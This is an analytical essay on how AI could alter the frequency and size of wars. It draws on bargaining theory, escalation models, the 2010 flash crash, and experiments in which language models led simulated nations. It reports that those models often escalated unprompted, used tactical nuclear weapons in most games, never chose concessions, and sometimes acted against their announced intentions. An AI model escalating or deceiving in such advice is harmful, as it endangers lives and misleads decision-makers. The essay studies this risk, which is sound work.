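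Clifton and colleagues identify a problem that even perfect honesty and reliable promises would not solve. In Goldstein's example, A might commit to accepting no less than 0.6, expecting B to give in. B would do better to accept the remaining 0.4, or slightly more, than to fight. But if B had already made the same commitment, the demands would add up to 1.2, and both sides would be bound to a war neither wanted. This mistake is easier to make when actors can make firm commitments quickly.

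Rivals could reduce the damage by agreeing on a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining if their first commitments clash. Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its owner values. An opponent could then threaten the harmless act, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, expects advanced AI systems to use failsafes of this general kind by default. But *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that the systems or their human overseers might make these failsafes unavailable by mistake.

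AI systems might also acquire preferences that make compromise harder. Clifton notes that if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, they could reward a willingness to accept a loss in order to inflict a larger one on a rival. Even mild spite of this kind would narrow the range of deals that both sides accept. In Goldstein's example, the range would shrink from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53 if A and B each valued a loss to the other at half as much as an equal gain to themselves. If they valued the two equally, both would accept only an equal split.

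Much therefore depends on which abilities AI systems gain first. Clifton thinks the danger may be greatest early on, when they could start destructive conflicts but could not yet inspect one another or redesign themselves to be trustworthy. Rivals might also skip the redesign because it would slow them down. Small improvements could increase the danger, for instance by making threats credible enough to tempt more actors into using them.

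### Why a war stops short of total war

Enemies keep bargaining after a war begins, partly over how far to escalate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they often limit a war without a formal agreement by recognising an obvious stopping place, which he called a focal point. A coastline can serve as one, because an attack across water is a clear break with what came before. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is another.

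Goldstein illustrates the choice with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both do best by limiting the war, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A recognised boundary can give both sides that confidence.

Humans fighting with AI tools would keep many of these boundaries, because they would still have borders, cities and civilians. An AI system might have no equivalents, so it would gain nothing from a rule such as "spare our cities and we will spare yours". Disagreement about what counts as escalation could then push a limited war towards a total one. Some wars that would otherwise have been moderate in size would become enormous, even if wars broke out no more often.

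Two AI systems might share focal points that people would not think of, such as particular data centres or networks. The lack of shared focal points is therefore a stronger reason to expect unlimited wars between humans and AI than between AI systems.

### Experiments with language models as leaders

Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues ran some of the first of these experiments, using five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, one model made the decisions for all eight fictional nations over 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one that began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

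All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario with no incident, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate over the two weeks. Some simulations became more than 50% more severe in a single turn, on a score that gave violent and nuclear actions the most weight. The average number of hostile actions per simulation in the scenario with no incident comes closer than anything else in these experiments to a distribution of severity:

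| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 base model | 33.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

The more severe an action was, the less often GPT-3.5 took it, which matches the pattern in the war record. The base model, which had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm, took more nuclear actions than violent conventional ones. How developers train a system may therefore affect whether the frequency of actions falls steadily as severity rises. But these are counts of actions, and one simulated war could include actions of differing severity, so they do not show how many conflicts stayed small.

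Later models are not clearly more restrained. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, found similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more detailed simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

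At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

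GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Its typical peak rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike, and its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back on the turn in which it launched its most extreme attack. An AI that forecasts well in ordinary conditions could therefore still fail to predict the move that makes a crisis catastrophic.

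The rules of Payne's game explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear exchanges destroyed forces on both sides, but the winner did not have to give those losses any weight. One side's gain was also the other's loss, which left little room for the kind of settlement Fearon described. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems would behave if both sides could gain by stopping.

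A much simpler experiment found more restraint. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing. Attacking a passive opponent brought the best result, but mutual peace was better than mutual war. When two players did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. The share fell to 42.5% when they could exchange non-binding messages. It rose to 81.3% with three players and to 100% when two players knew the game had ten rounds. War ended the game immediately, so the experiment offers evidence about how wars start but not about how large they grow.

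Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions on a much larger scale, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models to many variations of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of cases, but to threaten or use them in 8% to 23%.

This figure is far lower than Payne's 95% partly because it measures nuclear use per decision, while Payne's measures it per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear attack. Payne's rules and the pressure of a continuing conflict could account for much of the remaining difference.

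### What the simulations can show about real conflict

These experiments show that language models can escalate without being told to, and that small changes in the situation can alter how far they go. The experiments don't provide a reliable rate of escalation. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a question only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, and Payne ran all his games in English.

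To learn whether AI systems escalate as states do, researchers need to compare them with people in the same position. Jensen and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they cite a wargame about the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models in a crisis over Greenland with records of territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Even a close match would be limited evidence, because historical records include only the crises that real leaders allowed to develop.

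None of these experiments reports how many people each simulated conflict killed. Payne's scale ranks nuclear threats above some actual nuclear attacks, so a conflict that peaks higher on the scale can kill fewer people. Researchers could run the same crisis thousands of times, record deaths in each period and calculate escalation factors like those for real wars. But their assumptions about how many people each weapon kills would strongly influence the result. A gap in death tolls between moderate and total disaster might come from these assumptions instead of the models' choices.

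### When many actors rely on the same models

Forecasts from the war record, such as those by Clauset and by Clare and Martin, usually treat wars as independent. Human leaders make similar mistakes, but they have different advisers, experiences and information. If many governments relied on a few AI models, one flaw could affect them all at once.

Suppose 20 crises occur in a decade, and each carries a 5% chance that an AI adviser will misread a rival and cause a war. If the errors are independent, one war occurs on average, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 400. Now suppose all the governments use the same model, which has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that causes the error in every crisis. The average is still one war, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 20.

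Some randomness in the model's answers would not help much. If the model had a 10% chance of having a flaw that caused the error in only half the crises, the average would again be one war, and the chance of five or more would be about 10%.

Correlated errors would therefore make peaceful periods less informative. In the first example, a decade would pass without war 36% of the time with independent errors and 95% of the time with the shared flaw. Correlated errors could also create larger wars, because several wars that began together could merge into one, as in Cederman's simulation. The sizes of past wars that began separately would be a poor guide to the size of the merged war.

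The evidence suggests that models share some errors but not all. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models, so governments that used different models would gain some protection. But seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. On average, the models chose them 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies, but it still shows that models from competing companies in the United States and China can have the same tendency.

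The crisis simulations cannot yet show how much it matters whether actors share a model. Rivera and colleagues used one model for all eight nations in every simulation, with no mixed group for comparison. In Payne's simulations, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But he ran each pairing only once, and in different scenarios. A better test would repeat the same crises with shared and mixed models, then count how often several conflicts broke out together.

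A shared model could also make war less likely. If both sides gave it the same information and trusted its estimate of who would win, they would have no disagreement to fight over. This benefit would disappear if each government fed the model its own secrets or asked it for reasons to be confident.

### Which parts of the human process carry over

Bargaining logic is the part of the model most likely to apply to AI-armed actors. It requires only that the parties weigh costs against their chances of winning and that neither is strong enough to ignore the other, so it would not apply to an actor with a decisive advantage. AI systems could still fight for the same reasons as states, but their costs and preferences might leave much less room for agreement.

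If human leaders keep control, we have good reason to expect conflicts of many sizes, because those leaders would still have populations to protect, familiar points at which to stop fighting, and rivals they must live with afterwards. The case for expecting the exponent to stay at 0.53 is much weaker, because AI could change how often power shifts suddenly and how long wars last. Governments' use of the same AI models could also make the largest wars more common than the historical record suggests, even if each government behaved much as before.

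If AI systems make the decisions, a continuous range of conflict sizes is plausible but far less certain. The simulations offer some support, since models facing similar crises stop escalating at different levels. But they provide almost no evidence about how AI systems would settle a conflict. Payne's models could end a game early only by winning, surrendering or destroying each other, and Chupilkin's games ended at the first attack. It is therefore unknown what ending rate the escalation model should use for AI systems, and that rate helps determine how many conflicts become enormous. Researchers could begin to estimate it by letting models negotiate ceasefires during a long simulated war in which both sides lose something they value every turn.

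## What would faster conflict do to the largest wars?

Faster conflict would make the largest wars more common only if fighting sped up more than peacemaking did. In the escalation model, the tail exponent depends on how far a war's intensity typically moves from its starting level before the war ends. If a war escalates twice as fast but ends in half the time, its intensity moves just as far.

AI could speed up fighting, decisions or weapons development. With faster fighting, forces find and destroy targets more quickly, so death tolls can change more within a year. In the model, this raises the variance rate, v. Faster decisions shorten the time between one side's move and the other's reply. That also raises v, because more rounds of attack and retaliation fit into a year, but it could also raise the ending rate, δ, if leaders used the extra speed to negotiate. Faster weapons development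 would bring new weapons into an ongoing war. Each new weapon could change the fighting abruptly, which would raise v, and a side that expected a better one next month would have less reason to settle now, which could lower δ.

### How the exponent responds to speed

Suppose AI doubled v while wars lasted as long in calendar time as they do now. Without drift, the exponent is a = √(2δ/v), so doubling v divides it by √2, lowering it from 0.53 to about 0.37. The chance that a war with 10 million deaths goes on to reach a billion is 100^(−a), which would rise from about 9% to about 18%.

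If wars also ended twice as fast, δ and v would both double and the exponent would stay at 0.53. The same is true when there is drift. If everything happens k times as fast, the formula becomes

a = (−kμ + √(k²μ² + 2k²vδ)) / (kv)

and k cancels. The table gives results for other combinations, assuming no drift.

| Escalation (v) | Endings (δ) | Exponent a | Wars of a given size that grow a hundredfold |
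|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 0.53 | 9% |
| 2 times as fast | As now | 0.37 | 18% |
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 0.53 | 9% |
| 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 0.75 | 3% |
| 2 times as fast | Half as fast | 0.27 | 30% |
| 10 times as fast | As now | 0.17 | 46% |

AI would probably speed up some kinds of ending more than others. Faster weapons could bring a military defeat sooner, but a negotiated peace also needs the consent of allies, legislatures and a public that may have been promised victory. Suppose that half of all endings keep pace with the fighting and the other half don't speed up at all. If the fighting were ten times as fast, wars would end 5.5 times as fast, and about 16% of them would grow a hundredfold. That share could not exceed 18% however fast the fighting became, because the ending rate would always rise at least half as much as the variance rate. Even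 partial progress in ending wars faster would therefore prevent the worst results in the table.

Faster killing could also raise death tolls without changing the exponent. If every war killed twice as many people but escalated and ended as before, the number of wars above any given size in the tail would rise by about 44% (a factor of 2^0.53).

The war record allows one rough comparison of slower and faster escalation, between civil wars and interstate wars. The yearly escalation factors for the two kinds of war in Model 3 of Clauset and colleagues would mean that fighting escalates about twice as fast between states as in civil wars. Interstate wars since 1946 have also been shorter, averaging 2.1 years against 3.5 for civil wars, so they have ended about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the escalation rate v and multiplying the ending rate δ by 1.7 would lower the exponent by only about 9%.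 If interstate wars do escalate twice as fast, their quicker endings have offset most of the effect on the exponent.

This comparison is weak evidence about AI, because Model 3 was not the only version that fitted and states differ from rebels in many ways besides speed. If the ending rate matters less than the formula implies, which one of the simulations gives some reason to suspect, faster peacemaking would offset less of the danger than the table suggests. Clauset and colleagues recommend studying interstate wars over shorter periods, and cite a dataset of individual battles from 1823 to 2003 that could show whether wars with faster-paced fighting also ended sooner.

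### What happened when trading outran people

Automated financial trading is the closest measured case of machines interacting faster than people can react. Its best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies it using records of individual trades.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. At one point their algorithms passed 27,000 contracts back and forth in about 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash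 crash, say regulators*. These trades raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

The E-mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The recovery began while the program that started the crash was still selling, which it did until 2:51.

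The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. The following month, American regulators approved circuit breakers for individual shares. The rules required exchanges nationwide to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

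Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower participants just as buyers were disappearing. The researchers recommend short automatic pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening, instead of taxes or limits on fast trading.

Much smaller crashes happen far more often. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. By comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate.

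The sizes of the events that lasted at least a second fitted a power law very well, but the fit broke down as Johnson and colleagues added shorter and shorter events. They attribute this to traders crowding into the same strategies. People can use many different strategies, but an algorithm that must act within milliseconds has to be simple. Traders then outnumber the available strategies, and large groups make the same move at the same moment. In their model, doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing in a crowded market, but raises it by only about 41% in a diverse one. Price changes in the crowded market no longer come in every size, so the power law disappears.

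If the same thing happened in war, speed could leave gaps in the range of conflict sizes as well as change the exponent. Modern AI systems can be more complex than the trading programs of 2010, but governments that relied on the same few models might still choose the same moves.

There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, events lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 0.9 to 1 second, and smaller samples pass the power-law test more easily. Second, *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) reports that in at least 60% of these events, most of the price change came from a single order to buy or sell. Those events were large from the start, without any rapid exchange between machines. A comparable military danger would be one very destructive strike, which slower retaliation would do little to prevent.

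### Why a war has no circuit breaker

An exchange can stop all its traders at once because they trade through its computers, but nobody can do this to two armies. A side that pauses alone gives its enemy time to attack, and even a pause on both sides may favour whichever side needs to rearm. Exchanges were also able to cancel the worst trades of the flash crash afterwards, which is impossible with deaths in a war.

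Falling prices eventually attract buyers who think the shares are worth more, but in Braun and colleagues' data, fewer than 40% of ultrafast events fully reversed within the next 100 trades. War has no equivalent of these buyers, and heavy losses can make both sides more determined to fight on.

In other respects, war is less likely than a market to run out of control. Algorithms can trade the same contract thousands of times at almost no cost, but a missile can be used only once, and a factory has to build its replacement. Ships and troops need days or weeks to move. Cyberattacks are more like trading because an attacker can repeat them quickly without new ammunition, though most do far less physical damage than bombs.

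Governments could still agree to pause wars, for example by halting attacks and holding a call between leaders whenever losses passed a set level. Suppose that v had doubled and that leaders paused each time a war grew tenfold. As a rough estimate from the escalation model, about three in ten of those pauses would have to end the war to bring the odds of a very large war back to today's level.

A committee advising American regulators thought the five-second trading pause during the flash crash had worked well, but warned that such a pause might be too short if important news were driving prices, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause in a military crisis could likewise give leaders time to discover a false alarm, but it would not resolve a real dispute.

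### How AI shortens the time to decide

AI has already made military planning much faster in experiments. In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools that took less than ten seconds to propose ways to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons (Henley 2025). Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the AI's plans were workable. In the next experiment in the series, the US Air Force found that AI made plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were workable 97% of the time, against 48% for the human plans. This comparison favors the AI because it sets the best system against typical human performance.

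Faster planning creates pressure to shorten the human steps that remain. Suppose staff need 19 minutes to plan a strike and a commander needs 10 to check it. If AI cuts planning to 1 minute, the whole process falls from 29 minutes to 11, and the commander's check takes 10 of those. Almost all further gains in speed would then have to come from checking less. Critics raised a similar concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

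Each rival gains an advantage over the other by being faster, so both may keep accelerating even if they would be safer going slowly. Johnson and colleagues describe the same race in finance, where a company laid a new transatlantic cable just to save five milliseconds. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that such a pace could make leaders feel compelled to strike first in a crisis between nuclear-armed states.

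In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to prepare a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", though China might have only protested if the ship had been boarded. Officials had time to find the mistake because a ship moves slowly, but they would have only minutes to check a mistaken report of incoming missiles.

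The time available for a nuclear decision ranges from minutes to weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. It is shortest under launch-on-warning, a policy of firing before an enemy's missiles land. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that among the Pentagon's uses of AI, nuclear command is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and other operations. The Pentagon used AI for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

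AI used outside nuclear forces could still cause a nuclear crisis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) points out that many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. The United States uses the same satellites to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If an AI-assisted cyberattack disabled such a satellite, the victim might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. With less time to investigate, it would be more likely to act on that mistake. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, sees a similar danger in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and on the Korean Peninsula, where AI could alert governments to an event long before they understood it.

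If false alarms doubled the number of wars but did not change how those wars developed, wars of every size would become twice as common and the power law's exponent would stay the same. Rushed retaliation during a war would raise v and make the tail heavier. A false alarm that led directly to a large nuclear attack would bypass escalation, and the curve of past wars would be a poor guide to how often that happens.

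### Could speed keep wars small?

AI can also give leaders more time to decide. When missiles are in the air, their flight time sets the deadline. If AI cuts the time analysts need to assess a warning from five minutes to one, leaders gain four minutes to think. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. The gain is smaller between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles arrive sooner. In a conventional crisis, the deadline depends on how soon the rival could act, and it shrinks as the rival's AI improves. Faster analysis is therefore more likely to help with a missile warning than with a confrontation between two fast-moving forces.

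Better advice might matter more than extra minutes to decide. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That would be hard to establish, because crises between nuclear powers are rare and provide few cases for testing such predictions. In Payne's simulated crises, a model failed to predict its opponent's most extreme attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, more reassuringly, that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions. But a leader can still start a war by making that decision in a hurry on the basis of a false report.

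Fast wars might also end before they could grow. Clauset and colleagues observe that very large interstate wars have rarely been short. They expect repeated escalation to be difficult because a state must keep building new capacity or taking resources from civilians. If AI allowed one side to win within weeks, the loser might not have time to conscript millions of soldiers or convert its factories. In the escalation model, the ending rate would then rise more than the variance rate, and the largest wars would become rarer.

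Plans for quick victories often fail, however. In 1914 the German army planned to defeat France in about six weeks, but alliances drew in one country after another and the war lasted four years. Acting slowly can also be a form of restraint. Clauset and colleagues suggest that Western countries may have avoided a dramatic Russian escalation by increasing their military aid to Ukraine gradually.

How much a short war limits deaths also depends on the weapons. The armies of the World Wars needed years to kill millions of soldiers because their governments had to recruit troops and manufacture arms during the fighting. Nuclear-armed states have already built their warheads and could fire many on the first day. A quick end to a war between such states would limit the death toll only if it came before a large nuclear exchange.

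## What would cheaper conflict do to the largest wars?

AI could make a war easier to start, reduce the lives and money needed to continue it, and reduce the resources needed to kill each additional person. Each of these changes would affect the curve of war sizes differently.

If wars became easier to start, more disputes would turn into wars. If killing became easier, each war would begin at a higher level of fighting. Neither change would alter the exponent if wars then developed as before. Making wars easier to continue, however, would affect how far they grow. A government that can replace its losses cheaply has less reason to scale down the fighting, which raises the drift, μ, and less reason to make peace, which lowers the ending rate, δ.

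The number of very large wars depends most on how easy it is to keep fighting. Doubling the number of wars would double the number that kill a billion people, and doubling the deaths in every war would raise that number by 44%. If continuing a war became easy enough to lower the exponent from 0.53 to 0.43, the number would more than triple, even if no more wars than before reached 10,000 deaths. The same change would raise the number of wars that kill a million people by only 58%.

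### The mass armies of the French Revolution

The best historical evidence comes from the spread of mass conscription, which gave governments a cheaper way to raise soldiers. Before 1789, European rulers fought mostly with mercenaries and professional troops. Revolutionary France called on its whole population, and the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that in 1793 "a force appeared that beggared all imagination". Other states copied the method over the next century, using schools, national symbols and political rights to win the loyalty of the people they conscripted.

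Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011), in *Testing Clausewitz*, returned to Cederman's earlier suggestion that nationalism made wars larger, using stricter statistics than his fitted lines. They listed 118 wars that began between 1495 and 1997 and involved at least one major power. Among wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, the tail exponent was 0.65 ± 0.1 before 1789 and 0.35 ± 0.07 afterwards. The chance that a war with 100,000 deaths would go on to reach 10 million therefore rose from 5% to 20%. If the exponent had not really changed, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 200 times. (The later value is lower than Clauset's 0.53 partly because his list includes wars between minor powers.)

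To date the change, they compared the wars in the 75 years before each possible date with those in the 75 years after it. The difference was significant at the 95% confidence level only for dates between 1780 and 1790. At the 90% level, the range widened to 1770–1810, and two weaker breaks appeared in the seventeenth century.

Larger populations and better weapons could also have made wars deadlier. Cederman and colleagues divided each war's deaths by the world's population at the time, and then by world income per head, their stand-in for technology. The shift remained both times. They also note that historians usually date industry's effect on warfare to the late nineteenth century, too late to explain the shift. For wars since 1816, they found no significant difference in the exponent between Europe, Asia and the Middle East, despite the regions' different economies and political systems.

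Their own explanation is that armies grow in response to each other. When one state mobilises, its neighbour finds it easier to persuade citizens to enlist, which in turn helps the first state recruit more. In their model, the number of soldiers, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = K S^(b + c)

Here K is a constant, b measures how strongly a state's mobilisation drives its own further growth, and c measures how strongly it responds to the enemy's mobilisation. Suppose that b + c is greater than 1, that war can break out at any moment during the build-up, and that deaths are proportional to the number of soldiers. War sizes then follow a power law with a = b + c − 1.

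The fall in the exponent implies that b + c dropped from 1.65 to 1.35. Cederman and colleagues interpret this as stronger feedback. A smaller sum can mean faster growth in their full equations because these use the share of the population under arms, and raising a fraction to a smaller power gives a larger number. With 1% of each population mobilised and everything else equal, armies would grow about four times as fast after the change. But their growth rate would respond less to further increases in size, since doubling both armies would multiply it by 2.5 instead of 3.1. The model therefore supports the claim of faster mobilisation more clearly than the claim of a stronger spiral between rivals.

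### How much depends on a few wars

Only 53 wars before 1789 and 19 since then reached the threshold of 10,000 deaths. The two World Wars account for 83% of all battle deaths on the list since 1789. Without them, the later exponent would be 0.43. For a fairer comparison, the two largest wars before 1789 can be removed as well, which gives an earlier exponent of 0.71. The gap is still wide, but chance would now produce one like it about 7 times in 100.

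A larger problem is that the period before 1789 was not uniform. None of the sixteenth-century wars on the list killed 100,000 people in battle. Applying the same formula to three periods instead of two gives a more gradual change:

| Wars beginning in | Wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths | Exponent a | Chance that a war with 100,000 deaths reaches 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 24 | 0.88 | 2% |
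| 1600–1788 | 29 | 0.53 | 9% |
| 1789–1997 | 19 | 0.35 | 20% |

Much of the fall came before the French Revolution. The difference between the second and third periods is small enough that chance alone would produce it about one time in six.

The dating test doesn't settle the matter either. When the two 75-year windows meet at 1785, they differ significantly if the test includes every war on the list, but mainly because small wars became more common. Nine of the 15 wars in the later window killed fewer than 10,000 people, compared with none of the 11 in the earlier window. Among wars above the threshold, the difference is not significant.

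Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found the same growth in small wars using similar data. The median war involving a great power killed 23,500 of the great powers' soldiers between 1648 and 1789, but only 5,800 between 1815 and 1913. The average fell from about 152,000 to 39,000. These figures leave out the Napoleonic Wars and both World Wars, which is why they seem to contradict the finding that wars became more severe. The typical war became smaller, but the largest wars grew so much that the average rises from about 100,000 before 1789 to 1.1 million after on the list that Cederman and colleagues used, which includes them.

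The checks for population and technology are also weaker than they look. World income per head rose less than tenfold between the early nineteenth century and 1997, while the largest war after 1789 killed about 2,200 times as many people as the smallest one above the threshold. Dividing death tolls by a number that varies so little can hardly change the exponent, whatever caused the shift. The regional comparison is even a problem for the theory, because if nationalism drives the exponent and spread at very different speeds around the world, as the paper argues, the exponent should differ more between regions than it does.

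These problems weaken the claim about 1789 more than the general claim that wars can grow larger when states can raise forces more cheaply. In the seventeenth century, European states were already building larger standing armies and better tax systems, which could explain the first drop in the exponent. Alliances, weapons and the quality of records also changed, so the pattern supports the general claim but does not prove it.

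### Armies that need no loyalty

Nationalism gave governments more soldiers, but it also gave the public more influence over war. Fearon argues that once monarchs claimed to rule for the good of the people instead of by divine right, they could lose their thrones after a damaging or failed war. He cites research by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which found that about 19% of governments that went to war between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during the war or within three years of its end, roughly twice the rate for governments at peace. The rate was 44% for governments that started a war and lost it. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne after a war, and the main danger of losing was debt.

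Studies of public opinion have measured this pressure more directly. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later found that Americans tolerated losses in Iraq better when they expected to win. Public opinion therefore restrains war, but unreliably, and a government can weaken this restraint by promising victory.

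If machines replaced soldiers, a government could keep the fighting power of a mass army without needing its citizens' loyalty or risking many of their lives. The escalation model gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that fear of losses reduces the intensity of fighting at a rate of μ = −v/4, while v and δ keep the values that produce an exponent of 0.53 without drift. The exponent is then

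a = 1/4 + √(1/16 + 0.53²) ≈ 0.84

Removing the brake returns a to 0.53, and the share of wars that grow a hundredfold rises from 2% to 9%.

A brake of this strength would be easy to notice. With the variance rate of 3.4 that the observed exponent requires, the intensity of a typical war would fall by more than half each year. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large interstate wars. Perhaps public opinion has never restrained these wars much, in which case replacing soldiers would remove little. But the drift is a net figure. Casualties might restrain a war while anger, alliances and the wish to justify past sacrifices push it upward by the same amount. Removing only the restraint would then leave an upward drift:

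| Drift μ | Exponent a | Wars that grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| −v/4 | 0.84 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.53 | 9% |
| +v/4 | 0.34 | 21% |

The upward pressure might weaken too. People who have not lost children in a war have less reason to demand revenge or to insist that the dead must not have died in vain. Monthly records of casualties, public support and fighting would help show which pressure was stronger in past wars.

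Civil wars offer a clearer case of a limit that machines could remove, because escalation does tend to slow in large ones. Clauset and colleagues list difficulty in recruiting and war fatigue among the possible reasons. They suggest testing this on the Chinese and American civil wars, in which the rebels could fight much as states do. If the explanation is right, those wars should have had more potential to escalate than most. Foreign support probably helps explain why the Greek civil war of 1946–49 killed 154,000 people in battle in a country of 7.4 million. A rebel group that could buy or build machines to fight for it would no longer be limited by a shortage of recruits, and the sizes of its wars might start to follow the heavier-tailed distribution of interstate wars.

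Machine armies would still cost money, which could make war more limited. Before 1789, rulers fought with hired troops and stopped when they could no longer pay them. If combat robots were expensive, governments might return to wars of that kind, which were frequent and long but rarely threatened a ruler's survival. Money would restrain governments much less if AI also ran the mines and factories that made the robots.

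### What drones have changed in Ukraine

Some of these costs are already falling in the war in Ukraine, though people still control most of the machines. By Ukraine's official count, its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). In September, drones caused about 70% of the Russian casualties that Ukraine recorded. These figures come from one side in the war, although Ukraine says it has video of every hit.

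Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, so successful attacks help supply further attacks. The system also gives units a reason to claim as many hits as they can, which makes verification important.

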